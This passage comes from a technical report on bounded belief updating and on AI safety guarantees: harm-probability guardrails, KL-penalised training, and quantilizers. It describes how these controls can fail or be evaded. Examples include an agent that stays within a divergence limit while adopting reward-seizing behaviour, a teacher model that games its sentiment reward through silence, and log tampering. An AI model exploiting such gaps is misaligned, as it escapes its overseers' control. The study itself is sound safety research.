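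The right ceiling also depends on the payoffs. If an act that people want were worth +20, the agent would stop deferring at 49%, so it would already ignore the supervisor at 60%. A rule that the agent must stop when ordered, whatever it believes, addresses the behaviour more directly. But a confident agent would, by its own reckoning, have a reason to get around either the rule or the limit.

The forum post itself makes the related point that uncertainty about its goal does not make an agent cautious unless the agent expects to learn more. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that running a dangerous machine causes people no loss and 10% sure that it causes a loss of 200. The average loss is 20, as in the original example. If the agent expects no further information, it acts as if it knew the loss to be 20, and runs the machine for an expected payoff of 0.70. If it is equally uncertain but can first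 ask which figure is right, it expects 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, so it will wait for the answer as long as waiting reduces its payoff by less than 0.11.

The post therefore suggests that safety proposals use the relative entropy the agent expects between its present and future beliefs instead of uncertainty. But this quantity shrinks toward zero with learning, as it did with repeated alarm readings, so caution that depends on it must eventually fade.

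A strict limit on updating could remove this caution from the start. With a ceiling of 0.1 nats, the worst possible answer would raise the agent's probability of the 200-unit loss from 10% to only about 26%. The expected payoff of running the machine would still be 0.39, so the agent would run it whatever the answer and have no reason to ask.

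## Update rules that keep beliefs close to the prior

Among all the distributions consistent with the evidence, Bayes's rule already picks the one nearest the prior. A stricter limit on belief change must therefore make the agent disregard some of its evidence, and which part it disregards depends on the limit.

### Bayes's rule as the smallest change

To see the rule this way, we have to compare joint distributions over the machine's condition and the readings. An alarm is compatible with any beliefs about the condition, so if we looked at the condition alone, the smallest change would be to leave those beliefs as they were. The agent's prior covers six combinations of condition and reading, and the three in which the alarm sounds have probabilities of 0.09, 0.045 and 0.009. Once the alarm has sounded, these three probabilities must sum to 1 instead of 0.144, and many distributions meet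 that requirement.

The chain rule splits the relative entropy from the old joint distribution to any of the new ones into two parts. The first comes from the change in the agent's probability for the reading. The evidence fixes it at −ln 0.144, or 1.938 nats, which is the alarm's surprise. The second is the gap between the agent's new beliefs about the condition and its old beliefs conditional on an alarm. This gap is zero only if the agent adopts the Bayesian posterior of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, so the minimum total is 1.938 nats. The belief change of 0.276 nats is smaller because it compares only the beliefs about the machine's condition.

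Caticha (2010), in *Entropic Inference*, argues that relative entropy is the only suitable quantity to minimise. He defines information as a constraint on beliefs and looks for a way to rank the distributions that satisfy it. He then discards every ranking that gives the wrong answer in cases where the right answer is clear, using three criteria:

- Evidence that does not concern some set of possibilities leaves their relative probabilities as they were.
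- The labels or coordinates we use for the possibilities make no difference.
- If the agent knows that two systems are independent, it gets the same result whether it treats them separately or together.

The argument rules out every way of ranking candidate posteriors except by their relative entropy with respect to the prior, but it settles only the order in which the agent should prefer them. Squaring every relative entropy would leave that order unchanged, so the argument gives no reason to treat 0.2 nats as twice as large a change as 0.1, or to set a limit at either value. It also doesn't protect the agent from bad evidence. As Caticha notes, false information still counts as information if the agent accepts it.

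### Which measures lead to Bayes's rule

Other measures besides relative entropy have this property. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, study an agent that receives information as a set of permitted distributions and moves to the one nearest its prior, under its own measure of distance. When the information is that some event has occurred, every f-divergence with a strictly convex f gives Bayes's rule. Conditionalizing multiplies the probabilities of all the possibilities within the event by the same factor. For a fixed total probability, strict convexity makes the sum of those possibilities' terms in the divergence smallest when their probabilities change in this way.

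The same reasoning applies to most of the measures in this report. The table shows the nearest distribution when the agent is certain that the alarm sounded and when it is 80% sure.

| Measure to minimise | Alarm certain | Alarm 80% certain |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, in either direction | Bayes's rule | Jeffrey's rule |
| Hellinger distance, chi-squared divergence | Bayes's rule | Jeffrey's rule |
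| Odds-ratio distance | Bayes's rule | Jeffrey's rule |
| Max-divergence | Bayes's rule | many ties |
| Total variation | many ties | many ties |
| Squared Euclidean distance | a different rule | a different rule |

(Where a measure is infinite because the certain alarm rules out silence, we compare only the possibilities that remain.)

Minimizing total variation does not single out one update, because total variation measures only how much probability moves. The agent has to move 0.856 from the silent possibilities to the others, and putting all of it on "dangerous" gives the same total variation as spreading it among them.

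Minimizing squared Euclidean distance does select an update, but a bad one. It adds the same amount to each remaining possibility, whatever its prior. After an alarm, each of the three gains 0.285, which gives 0.375 for safe, 0.330 for worn and 0.294 for dangerous. After silence, each gains 0.048, so the probability of danger rises from 0.01 to 0.049. The probability of danger therefore rises after either reading, and the agent could forecast before listening that it would rise to 0.084 on average. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses, since splitting "dangerous" into two kinds of danger would give danger two of the equal shares instead of one.

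### Uncertain and incomplete evidence

Jeffrey's rule, which the agent used when a faint noise left it 80% sure of an alarm, follows from the same principle. The probabilities of the three alarm possibilities must now sum to 0.8, and those of the three silent ones to 0.2. The nearest joint distribution keeps the old proportions within each group, which gives Jeffrey's weighted average. The joint distribution moves by 1.081 nats, compared with 1.938 for a certain alarm. Caticha derives the rule this way. Bayes's rule is the special case in which the weight is 1.

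Least-change updating also works for reports for which the agent has no likelihoods. Suppose an inspector says only that the probability of danger is between 4% and 30%. The agent's prior of 1% is below this range, so it moves to the nearest end, 4%, and scales the other two probabilities to 0.873 and 0.087. Running the machine then has an expected payoff of 0.07, so the agent runs it, even though the inspector's range goes up to 30%. Least-change updating is therefore not always cautious, because an agent whose prior is below the reported range always adopts the lowest probability of danger in that range.

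Comparative reports pose a different problem. If the inspector says that "dangerous" is at least as likely as "worn", the distribution closest to the prior depends on the direction in which relative entropy is measured.

| After "dangerous is at least as likely as worn" | Safe | Worn | Dangerous | Expected payoff of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising D(prior \|\| posterior) | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.10 |
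| Minimising D(posterior \|\| prior) | 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.31 |

The first agent stops the machine and the second runs it. The second meets the constraint partly by moving probability from "worn" to "safe", because this keeps its beliefs closer to the prior by its measure of distance. The warning therefore makes it more confident that the machine is safe. Dominiak and colleagues call it Bayesian disagreement when two agents share a prior, receive the same report and follow rules that both reduce to Bayes's rule for ordinary events, but end up with different beliefs.

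Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* derives the rule in the first row from axioms about the order and content of comparative statements. His agent moves just enough probability between the two events being compared to make them equally likely, and leaves everything else alone. Zhao shows that such an agent has a recency bias. Suppose one inspector says that "dangerous" is at least as likely as "worn", and another says that "worn" is at least as likely as "safe". If the agent hears them in that order, it finishes with probabilities of 0.475 for safe, 0.475 for worn and 0.05 for dangerous, which contradicts the first inspector. In the opposite order, it finishes with 0.495 for safe and 0.2525 each for worn and dangerous, which contradicts the second inspector.

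If the agent kept updating on the two statements alternately, all three probabilities would converge to one third, the only distribution near its path that satisfies both. An agent could reach this distribution directly by storing every constraint it has accepted and finding, among the distributions that satisfy them all, the one closest to its original prior. The problem doesn't arise when the likelihoods are known, because multiplying by them in any order gives the same result.

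### A ceiling on each update

Now add a ceiling, so that no update may move the agent's beliefs by more than B nats. Bayes's posterior is the distribution q that maximises

Σ q(h) × ln p(e | h) − D(q || p),

the expected log-likelihood minus the distance from the prior. If the posterior lies beyond the ceiling, the agent has to choose among the distributions with D(q || p) ≤ B. The best of these has the form

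q(h) ∝ p(h) × p(e | h)^η,

with η between 0 and 1. To derive it, we attach a price λ to each nat of distance and set the derivative with respect to each q(h) to zero. This gives ln q(h) = ln p(h) + (1/λ) × ln p(e | h) + a constant, so η is 1/λ. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. It is also the distribution within the ceiling that is nearest to the full posterior, as measured by D(q || posterior).

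With a ceiling of 0.1 nats, η is about 0.67 after the alarm sounds, and the probabilities are 0.745, 0.219 and 0.036. The ratio of "safe" to "dangerous" falls from 90 to about 20.7, just above the threshold of 20, so the agent keeps running the machine. It expects a payoff of 0.02 from running it, but the expected payoff under the full posterior is −0.625. Since the agent now runs the machine whether or not the alarm sounds, it loses the whole gain of 0.09 from listening to the alarm, a loss that Good's theorem leaves possible. A ceiling of 0.11 nats would have been enough for the agent to stop.

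The ceiling also limits the agent's response to bad news but not to good news, since silence moves its beliefs by only 0.017 nats. The agent can work out beforehand that its probability of danger will fall, on average, from 0.010 to 0.006 after one reading, which violates the martingale property. The bias is always toward complacency because the unexpected reading here is the bad one.

Stronger evidence makes the problem worse. The inspector described earlier reports "not safe" for every faulty machine and for only one safe machine in 10,000. After this report, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of "safe" from 0.90 to 0.0009. With the ceiling, it falls only to 0.743, and the agent runs the machine for an expected payoff of 0.23. If the inspector never made mistakes, the agent could not accept the report, because every distribution that gives "safe" a probability of zero is at least 2.303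 nats from the prior, which is above the ceiling.

A limit on each update also depends on what counts as one update. If a log reports a hundred alarms together, the ceiling of 0.1 nats leaves the agent at 0.745, 0.219 and 0.036, the same as after a single alarm. The likelihoods for a hundred alarms are those for one alarm raised to the power of 100, so the agent reaches the same beliefs by choosing a smaller η. If the same alarms arrive one at a time, the second moves the agent to 0.541, 0.375 and 0.084, and the agent stops the machine. Enough further alarms bring it arbitrarily close to certainty. This limit therefore only delays the change, and whoever groups the evidence into updates controls the length of the delay.

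### A ceiling on the total change

A limit on the distance from the original prior does not have this weakness, as long as the agent keeps that prior and all its evidence. With a total limit of 1 nat, the first alarm has its full effect and the agent stops the machine. The posterior after two alarms is 1.352 nats from the prior, so the second alarm moves the agent's belief only as far as the limit.

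After that, more alarms don't change the agent's beliefs. Its probabilities are 0.328 for safe, 0.515 for worn and 0.157 for dangerous, whether it has heard three alarms or a hundred. Bayes's rule would make it almost certain of danger after a hundred alarms in a row, which are about 3 × 10^25 times as probable from a dangerous machine as from a worn one.

Other evidence could raise the probability of "dangerous" somewhat further, but not above about 36%. The increase is largest when the evidence favours "dangerous" equally over both of the other hypotheses. A probability of about 36% is enough to make the agent stop the machine. But if the agent could also evacuate the building, and this was worthwhile only if the probability of "dangerous" was above 50%, it would never do so.

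To become certain of a hypothesis with prior probability p, an agent must change its beliefs by −ln p nats. A ceiling of B nats on total change therefore allows certainty only about hypotheses with a prior of at least e^(−B). For B = 1, the minimum prior is about 0.37, so this agent can become certain that the machine is safe but not that it has either fault. The ceiling thus protects the agent's initial beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

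### Tempering when the hypotheses are wrong

The best evidence for tempering comes from statistics, where it helps with a particular kind of misspecification. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested it on linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs. The true quantity depended on four inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. The Bayesian method considered models with 0 to 50 inputs, all of which assumed that the random error was equally large everywhere. But half the data points had no error and lay exactly at zero, while the other half had twice the error variance that the best model would assign.

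One of the models still gave the best possible predictions, and it had substantial prior probability. But standard Bayes shifted probability toward models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its average squared prediction error was roughly three times that of the best model. It eventually recovered, but much later when the researchers allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. When they made the noise equal everywhere, so that the assumption was true, standard Bayes did very well with either limit.

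Grünwald and van Ommen then used a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η, and chose η from the data. Their method tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and records the expected loss from predicting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior. It keeps the value with the smallest total loss. In a related example with 100 data points and polynomial curves, it chose an η of about 0.4 and avoided the wild curves that standard Bayes produced. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many data points to predict as well as it did with a correct model. This is what one would hope for, since half the points carried almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

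The method scores single hypotheses because an average of many can forecast well even when each one is poor. In this experiment, standard Bayes gave good probability forecasts by mixing poor models, and the mixture resembled none of them. When the researchers chose η by the usual Bayesian criterion, which scores the mixture, they got a value close to 1 and the problem remained.

Their experiments show that tempering can correct Bayesian inference when it fails, but they describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. The problem shrank when the error-free points had a little error, and one standard prior avoided it until the share of error-free points rose.

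They also lend little support to a fixed ceiling. Here the learning rate came from the agent's record of predictions, whereas a ceiling sets η by distance alone and so limits the response to true and false alarms alike. Tempering also worked because a good model was available, but in the weak battery case the agent has no good hypothesis. With an η of 0.5, the odds of "safe" against "worn" would grow by a factor of about 1,700 instead of 2.8 million, and the agent would still be almost certain that a dangerous machine was safe.

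### Floors and distrust

A designer can set a minimum for the likelihoods instead of limiting the change in belief. For example, the agent might assume that any single report has at least a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the machine's condition. With two possible reports, every likelihood then lies between 0.05 and 0.95. For any prior, a single report can change the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of 19, an odds-ratio distance of 2.94, and can move the agent's beliefs by at most 1.08 nats.

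This floor doesn't change the alarm's likelihoods, because the smallest of them is 0.1. It does change the inspector's. A report of "not safe" now has likelihoods of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, so the agent's probabilities become 0.321, 0.611 and 0.068, and it stops the machine. If the report proves to be a mistake, the agent can undo the update from its posterior alone, which it could not do if it had treated the inspector as infallible. The order of the reports also makes no difference, and the agent keeps the martingale property by its own forecast, because it is still a Bayesian that assumes its sources are less reliable. The drawback is that it underreacts to a source that is more than 95% reliable, until a second independent report makes up for it.

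A floor does not stop small changes from adding up. It has to apply to each reading separately, because an agent that applied it to ten silences at once would treat them as weaker evidence than the same ten silences taken one by one.

A more flexible version lets the floor depend on how far the agent trusts the source. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, represent a distrustful agent as a Bayesian who replaces the stated likelihood of a signal with

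τ × (stated likelihood) + (1 − τ) × (likelihood if the source is not what it claims to be),

where τ is the degree of trust. They reach this formula by listing the axioms that characterise Bayesian updating and dropping one, which requires the posterior to depend only on the ratios of the likelihoods. An agent with complete trust reacts in the same way to a common signal and a rare one if their likelihoods have the same ratios. An agent with doubts does not. Their example is an email in which a colleague asks for money, a request so unusual that the recipient suspects a scam.

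Suppose the agent has 90% trust in the alarm and thinks that a faulty alarm would sound half the time, whatever the machine's condition. The likelihoods of an alarm become 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86, and the posterior is 0.702, 0.251 and 0.048. The agent still stops the machine. Now suppose the alarm is a hundred times rarer, with stated likelihoods of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, and everything else is the same. An agent that fully trusted the alarm would respond exactly as before, but this agent's posterior is 0.893, 0.096 and 0.011, so it keeps the machine running. Its probability that the alarm is faulty has risen from 10% to 97%.

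That reaction is correct if the doubt is justified, but it creates a problem for safety. Warnings of catastrophe are rare, so an agent that generally distrusts its sources will discount them most. Distrust also favours what the agent already believes. After an ordinary alarm, its probability that the device is faulty rises from 10% to 28%, and after silence it falls to 6%, because the agent expected silence. Noor and Yang show that their model produces a form of confirmation bias in this way, even though the agent makes no error of reasoning.

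Dominiak and colleagues allow for partial trust more simply, by letting the agent stop partway between its prior and the nearest permitted distribution. They cite evidence that people do something similar, such as professional radiologists giving too little weight to an AI system's predictions. If the agent always stops halfway, the alarm changes its probabilities to 0.763, 0.201 and 0.036. Unlike the ceiling, this rule reduces the effect of good and bad news in the same proportion, so it causes no predictable drift. But the agent trusts a well-tested source no more than a dubious one.

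The next table compares the expected payoff of running the machine under each rule, after an alarm and after a "not safe" report from the inspector who wrongly gives that report for one in 10,000 safe machines. The agent stops the machine when the expected payoff is negative.

| Rule | After an alarm | After "not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | −0.63 | −2.00 |
| Ceiling of 0.1 nats per update | 0.02 | 0.23 |
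| Ceiling of 1 nat in total | −0.63 | −1.07 |
| Halfway to the posterior | 0.04 | −0.65 |
| At least 5% error in every report | −0.63 | −1.04 |
| 90% trust in the source | −0.26 | −1.03 |

The last two rules give nearly the same result for the inspector because 10% distrust, meaning a 10% chance that the signal is no better than a coin toss, amounts to a floor of 0.05. They differ on the alarm because distrust weakens every signal, while the floor affects only signals whose stated reliability exceeds what it allows. Only the strict ceiling lets the agent run the machine after the stronger warning.

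### Revising values by the smallest change

A speculative proposal from August 2026 would apply least-change updating to an AI system's values. The system would hold a probability distribution over many moral theories instead of a single goal. When people offered new arguments, experiences or preferences, it would consider the distributions that took them into account and adopt the one with the smallest relative entropy from its current distribution. Fixed bounds would always prevent the system from closing off options irreversibly, reducing the set of beings whose interests count, taking control of moral inquiry away from humans or leaving anyone below a minimum level of welfare. It would log each revision and the reasons for it so that people could reverse mistakes.

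The minimum-relative-entropy rule would contribute little to the system's safety. It keeps the system from changing its beliefs more than a new constraint requires, but it accepts the constraint. If someone persuades the system that a theory with a probability of 1% deserves 99%, the rule moves the system to the nearest distribution that complies, which is 4.5 nats away. The protection has to come from deciding what counts as moral evidence. The proposal therefore calls for independent checks on where the evidence came from, but does not specify their design.

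Moral arguments also tend to be comparative, and least-change rules give different results for comparisons. If an argument shows that one minor theory is at least as plausible as another, the system may leave its most probable theory at 90% or raise it to 94%, depending only on the direction of the relative entropy. If it starts each revision from its latest distribution, it can also lose the effect of earlier arguments, as Zhao's agent did, so anyone who controls the order of the debate can influence the outcome. Storing all the accepted constraints and applying them together to the original distribution would remove the effect of order, but no distribution would satisfy contradictory constraints.

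Calling the process Bayesian would not settle these questions. Dominiak and colleagues prove that almost any way of responding to such statements has a Bayesian justification if we treat the statements as messages and can freely choose how probable each message is under each hypothesis. Tests can establish these likelihoods for the alarm, but there is no agreed way to establish how probable an argument would be if a given moral theory were true.

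The log and the aversion to ruling things out are more useful because they would help keep revisions reversible, as would a minimum value for the likelihoods. But none of these would reverse the system's actions, so no update rule could replace the bound on irreversible actions. That bound limits what the system does, whatever it has come to value, and would be just as useful if the system revised its values in some other way.

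## Safety guarantees from posteriors and divergence limits

Several published safety guarantees restrict an agent's actions without changing how it updates its beliefs. Some use the agent's posterior to judge which actions are too risky. Others keep the agent's actions close to a trusted person's, measuring the difference with one of the divergences we have so far applied to beliefs.

### A bound on the probability of harm

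The agent in charge of the machine could refuse any act whose risk is above some level, but the risk depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a day's running causes an accident with probability 0.001 if the machine is safe, 0.05 if it is worn and 0.5 if it is dangerous. After the agent observes silence, the posterior-weighted average of these probabilities is 0.004. If the machine is dangerous, the true risk is 120 times as high.

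Bengio and colleagues look for an estimate that is at least as high as the true risk, without knowing which hypothesis is true. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory but could be outvoted. Always following the most pessimistic member would never understate the risk, but it would let one member with a far-fetched theory veto every act. They therefore use the most pessimistic hypothesis among those that the evidence leaves plausible. A guardrail then rejects any act whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

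The first version of the guarantee assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the agent has countably many distinct hypotheses and gives the true one a positive prior. To assess an act, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the risk that the hypothesis assigns to the act, and picks the hypothesis with the largest product. After enough observations, the risk under this cautious hypothesis is never below the true risk.

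The proof uses a theorem by Joseph Doob, which shows that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true hypothesis. After that, no other hypothesis is more probable. If a less probable hypothesis still has the largest product of posterior probability and risk, it must assign a higher risk than the true hypothesis does.

After an alarm, the products for safe, worn and dangerous are 0.0006, 0.016 and 0.031, so the agent follows "dangerous" and estimates the risk at 0.5. After silence, they are 0.0009, 0.0026 and 0.0006, so it follows "worn" and estimates the risk at 0.05. If the machine is dangerous, the second estimate is ten times too low, because one reading is not enough for the guarantee to apply. On average, "dangerous" needs about six readings to overtake "worn". But an agent that doesn't know the truth can't tell when it has seen enough readings, which makes this version hard to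 rely on.

### The general case

The second version allows observations to depend on each other and on the agent's actions. The posterior of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Because the true hypothesis generates the evidence, the reciprocal of its posterior does not increase on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

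The agent ranks its hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis never leaves this set. While the true hypothesis is in the set, the highest risk that any member assigns to an act is at least the true risk of that act.

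The agent needs an α below 0.0005 to cover "dangerous", which has a prior of 0.01, at 95% confidence. Suppose it uses 0.0004. After one silence, "dangerous" has a posterior of 0.0012 and stays in the set, so the estimated risk of running the machine is 0.5. After a second silence, the posterior falls to 0.00013 and the agent drops "dangerous" from the set, which lowers the estimate to 0.05. A dangerous machine begins with two silences only 1% of the time, well within the 5% that the guarantee allows.

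Extending the guarantee to less probable hypotheses makes the agent more cautious. If the true hypothesis might have a prior of one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million, and any hypothesis with a posterior above α can block an act.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose average rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so the agent had 1,024 possible lists to consider. The agent sought high rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, which otherwise lasted up to 25 rounds. They ran 10,000 games for each setting.

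The second guardrail rarely rejected an option when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the posterior average of the risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee in this game would need an α below about one in 20,000, so a guardrail with that guarantee would tend to be overcautious. The risk estimates exceeded the true risk more often than the theory guaranteed. At high α, however, this was mostly true for the less dangerous options, and the estimate was usually too low for options with a true risk of 0.5.

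### When the true hypothesis is missing

Both versions require the agent to give the true hypothesis a positive prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft forum post, argues that this condition is as hard to check as safety itself. Checking it would require verifying that the agent's hypotheses include a correct model of everything relevant to harm, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the bound. According to the post, the guarantee has no approximate version that holds when the condition fails.

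In the example of the dangerous machine with the weak battery, the agent drops both "worn" and "dangerous" from its set after 100 readings with 20 alarms. It then estimates the risk of running the machine at 0.001, when the true risk is 0.5. The bound fails even though the agent keeps the hypothesis that best forecasts the alarm, because that hypothesis can be badly wrong about accidents.

The condition is weaker than the post suggests, though. The proof of the general version requires only one hypothesis that assigns the evidence its true probability and never understates the risk, even if it is wrong about everything else. An approximate probability is also enough. If the evidence's true probability is never more than k times the probability this hypothesis assigns it, the same proof works with α replaced by α/k.

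A designer can therefore add pessimistic hypotheses that fit many kinds of evidence. For example, one could be that the machine is dangerous and its alarm sounds at an unknown rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand. The 100 readings are only about ten times as probable under the true rate of 20% as under this hypothesis. With a prior of just 0.001, the hypothesis would end with a posterior of about 0.009, stay in the set and keep the estimated risk at 0.5. This only helps with failures the designer can imagine in outline, so the post's main objection still stands for an agent that acts in the wider world.

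Another objection in the post is that the proofs cover only countably many hypotheses. If an alarm's rate can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact rate a probability of zero. This seems a smaller problem, and the post describes it as tractable. Suppose the true rate is 0.9003 and the agent considers only rates with three decimal places. The log-likelihood of 0.900 is lower than that of the true rate by about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per reading on average, so the expected gap after a million readings is only half a nat. Bengio and colleagues also cite existing theorems under which the posterior concentrates around the true value when the hypotheses vary smoothly with a few parameters.

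Another difficulty is that data cannot settle what "harm" means while the log works, because "harm has occurred" and "the log records that harm has occurred" lead to the same forecasts. If the log fails, the evidence will wrongly favour the second hypothesis. The cautious set helps because, with a small enough α, it contains both hypotheses until the first failure. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

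The bound also assumes exact posteriors, which no one can compute for a realistic range of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate them, but an agent that proposes actions might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A different kind of guarantee is based on comparing policies, which are rules that give each act a probability in each situation. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent to earn as much reward as possible and often add a penalty for moving away from a base policy, measured by the relative entropy D(new policy || base policy). Developers of language models commonly do this, using the model from before this stage of training as the base.

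*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that training with this penalty amounts to approximating a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the penalty subtracts λ units of reward for each nat of divergence, the ideal policy is proportional to the base policy times e^(reward/λ), by the same calculation that gave the tempered posterior. But this evidence is a number somebody chose, and if it is wrong, the policy moves in the wrong direction, as the agent's beliefs did when someone wired the alarm backwards.

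The divergence limit is meant to contain that damage. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the limit may not restrain an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

Part of the problem is that an agent can be close to an imitator of a person but far from the person. Suppose a trusted operator never runs the machine after an alarm, but an imitator of the operator does so with probability 1%. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operator, because the agent sometimes does something the operator never does. Training makes D(operator || imitator) small, only 0.01 nats here, but that does not bound D(agent || operator), which is the divergence that matters for safety.

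The main argument concerns new situations. It assumes that the imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Something simple happens for the first time, such as an alarm on a Sunday.
2. For every program that predicts the operator's behaviour, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until the first Sunday alarm. After that, it predicts acts that earn the agent nearly the maximum reward, by any means.
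3. The two programs have fitted the record equally well, so the evidence has not changed their relative odds. If the longer one needs 30 extra bits, the longer programs still hold at least 2⁻³⁰ of the total probability, or about one part in a billion.
4. The agent can wait for the Sunday alarm and then do what the longer programs predict. The imitator gives any such course of action at least a billionth of the probability that the agent gives it. The relative entropy is therefore at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over the agent's whole life.

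In the theorem, the number of extra bits is a small constant plus the lengths of the descriptions of the reward, the new event, and a number that combines the target reward with how well the imitator predicted the past. It does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen. As the data grows, some simple events occur for the first time, but others still haven't occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Collecting more data therefore doesn't let developers safely relax the limit by much.

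This conclusion is alarming only if earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work, which argued that a highly capable agent could maximize its reward by seizing control of whatever issues the reward. The theorem is also about an imitator that no computer can run, so how far it applies to real systems is an empirical question.

A limit on total variation would be worse than one on relative entropy, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under a total variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising acts. It could move 1% of its probability to an act that the operator would never take. A finite limit on relative entropy at least rules out any act that has zero probability under the base policy.

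### The language-model experiment

To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B served as the base policy and also wrote the student's replies. A separate program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are short pieces of text. The researchers fixed the total relative entropy at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

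With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. Silence also left room for more replies. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little divergence, because a model assigns a high probability to an empty turn when the previous several were empty. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher pursued the same strategy with partial success.

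The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Ten nats is enough to switch completely to behaviour that the base model produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They did not check the data, but if they are right, the agent diverged further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them, as the theory predicts.

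In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty turns stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat agent, even though the average divergence per token fell. A low average per token therefore doesn't rule out a lasting change in behaviour.

The experiment shows that an agent can steer a predictive model into simple, unhelpful behaviour with little divergence from it. The theorem also requires that policies with very high reward are usually simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The evidence comes from a single task, with three 20-nat runs and four 10-nat runs. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to get much less reward.

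### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person, selected by the same rule as in the harm bound, and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses about the operator remain after an alarm. Under one, the operator always stops the machine, and under the other, the operator runs it 5% of the time. The lowest probabilities are 0.95 for stopping and 0 for running. These sum to 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

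If the true policy is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the trusted person does. A policy within B nats of this imitator is therefore also within B nats of the trusted person. As in the harm bound, the true policy must have a positive prior, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Requests for help become rare because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time.

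Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Training several models and using the lowest of their probabilities might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis. Staying close to human behaviour may also keep an agent from doing useful things that people can't.

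### Limits on ratios and on chi-squared divergence

A limit on the largest probability ratio gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the largest ratio. A quantilizer ranks the acts a base policy might take by expected payoff, keeps the best ones that together have probability q under that policy, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities. No act becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base policy, so the quantilizer's max-divergence from that policy, the same measure used for beliefs, is at most ln(1/q).

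The expected value of any non-negative loss can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody has thought to measure that loss. If the operator's acts cause an average loss of 0.001 units a day from accidents, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes an average of at most 0.1 units a day. A limit on relative entropy gives no such guarantee, because it allows a rare catastrophe to become many thousands of times more probable.

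The difference also matters for the Sunday alarm. Suppose the imitator gives the reward-seizing policy a probability of 2⁻³⁰. A limit of 1 nat on relative entropy would let the agent adopt that policy with a probability of up to about 6%, while the same limit on max-divergence would allow only about 2.5 in a billion.

A strict ratio limit also rules out most of what an optimiser could achieve. If the agent needs plans that the imitator would produce only once in a billion tries, q must be about one in a billion, which makes the harmful policy fully available again. Limiting each act separately is not enough either, because if the agent makes 30 choices in a row with q = 0.5 each time, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach 2³⁰.

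Chi-squared divergence offers a middle course, which Laidlaw and co-authors proposed for policies in 2025. Suppose an agent maximises a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward, under the base policy, is r. We measure the gain in each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. If the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the base is X, then

true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × X) ] / r.

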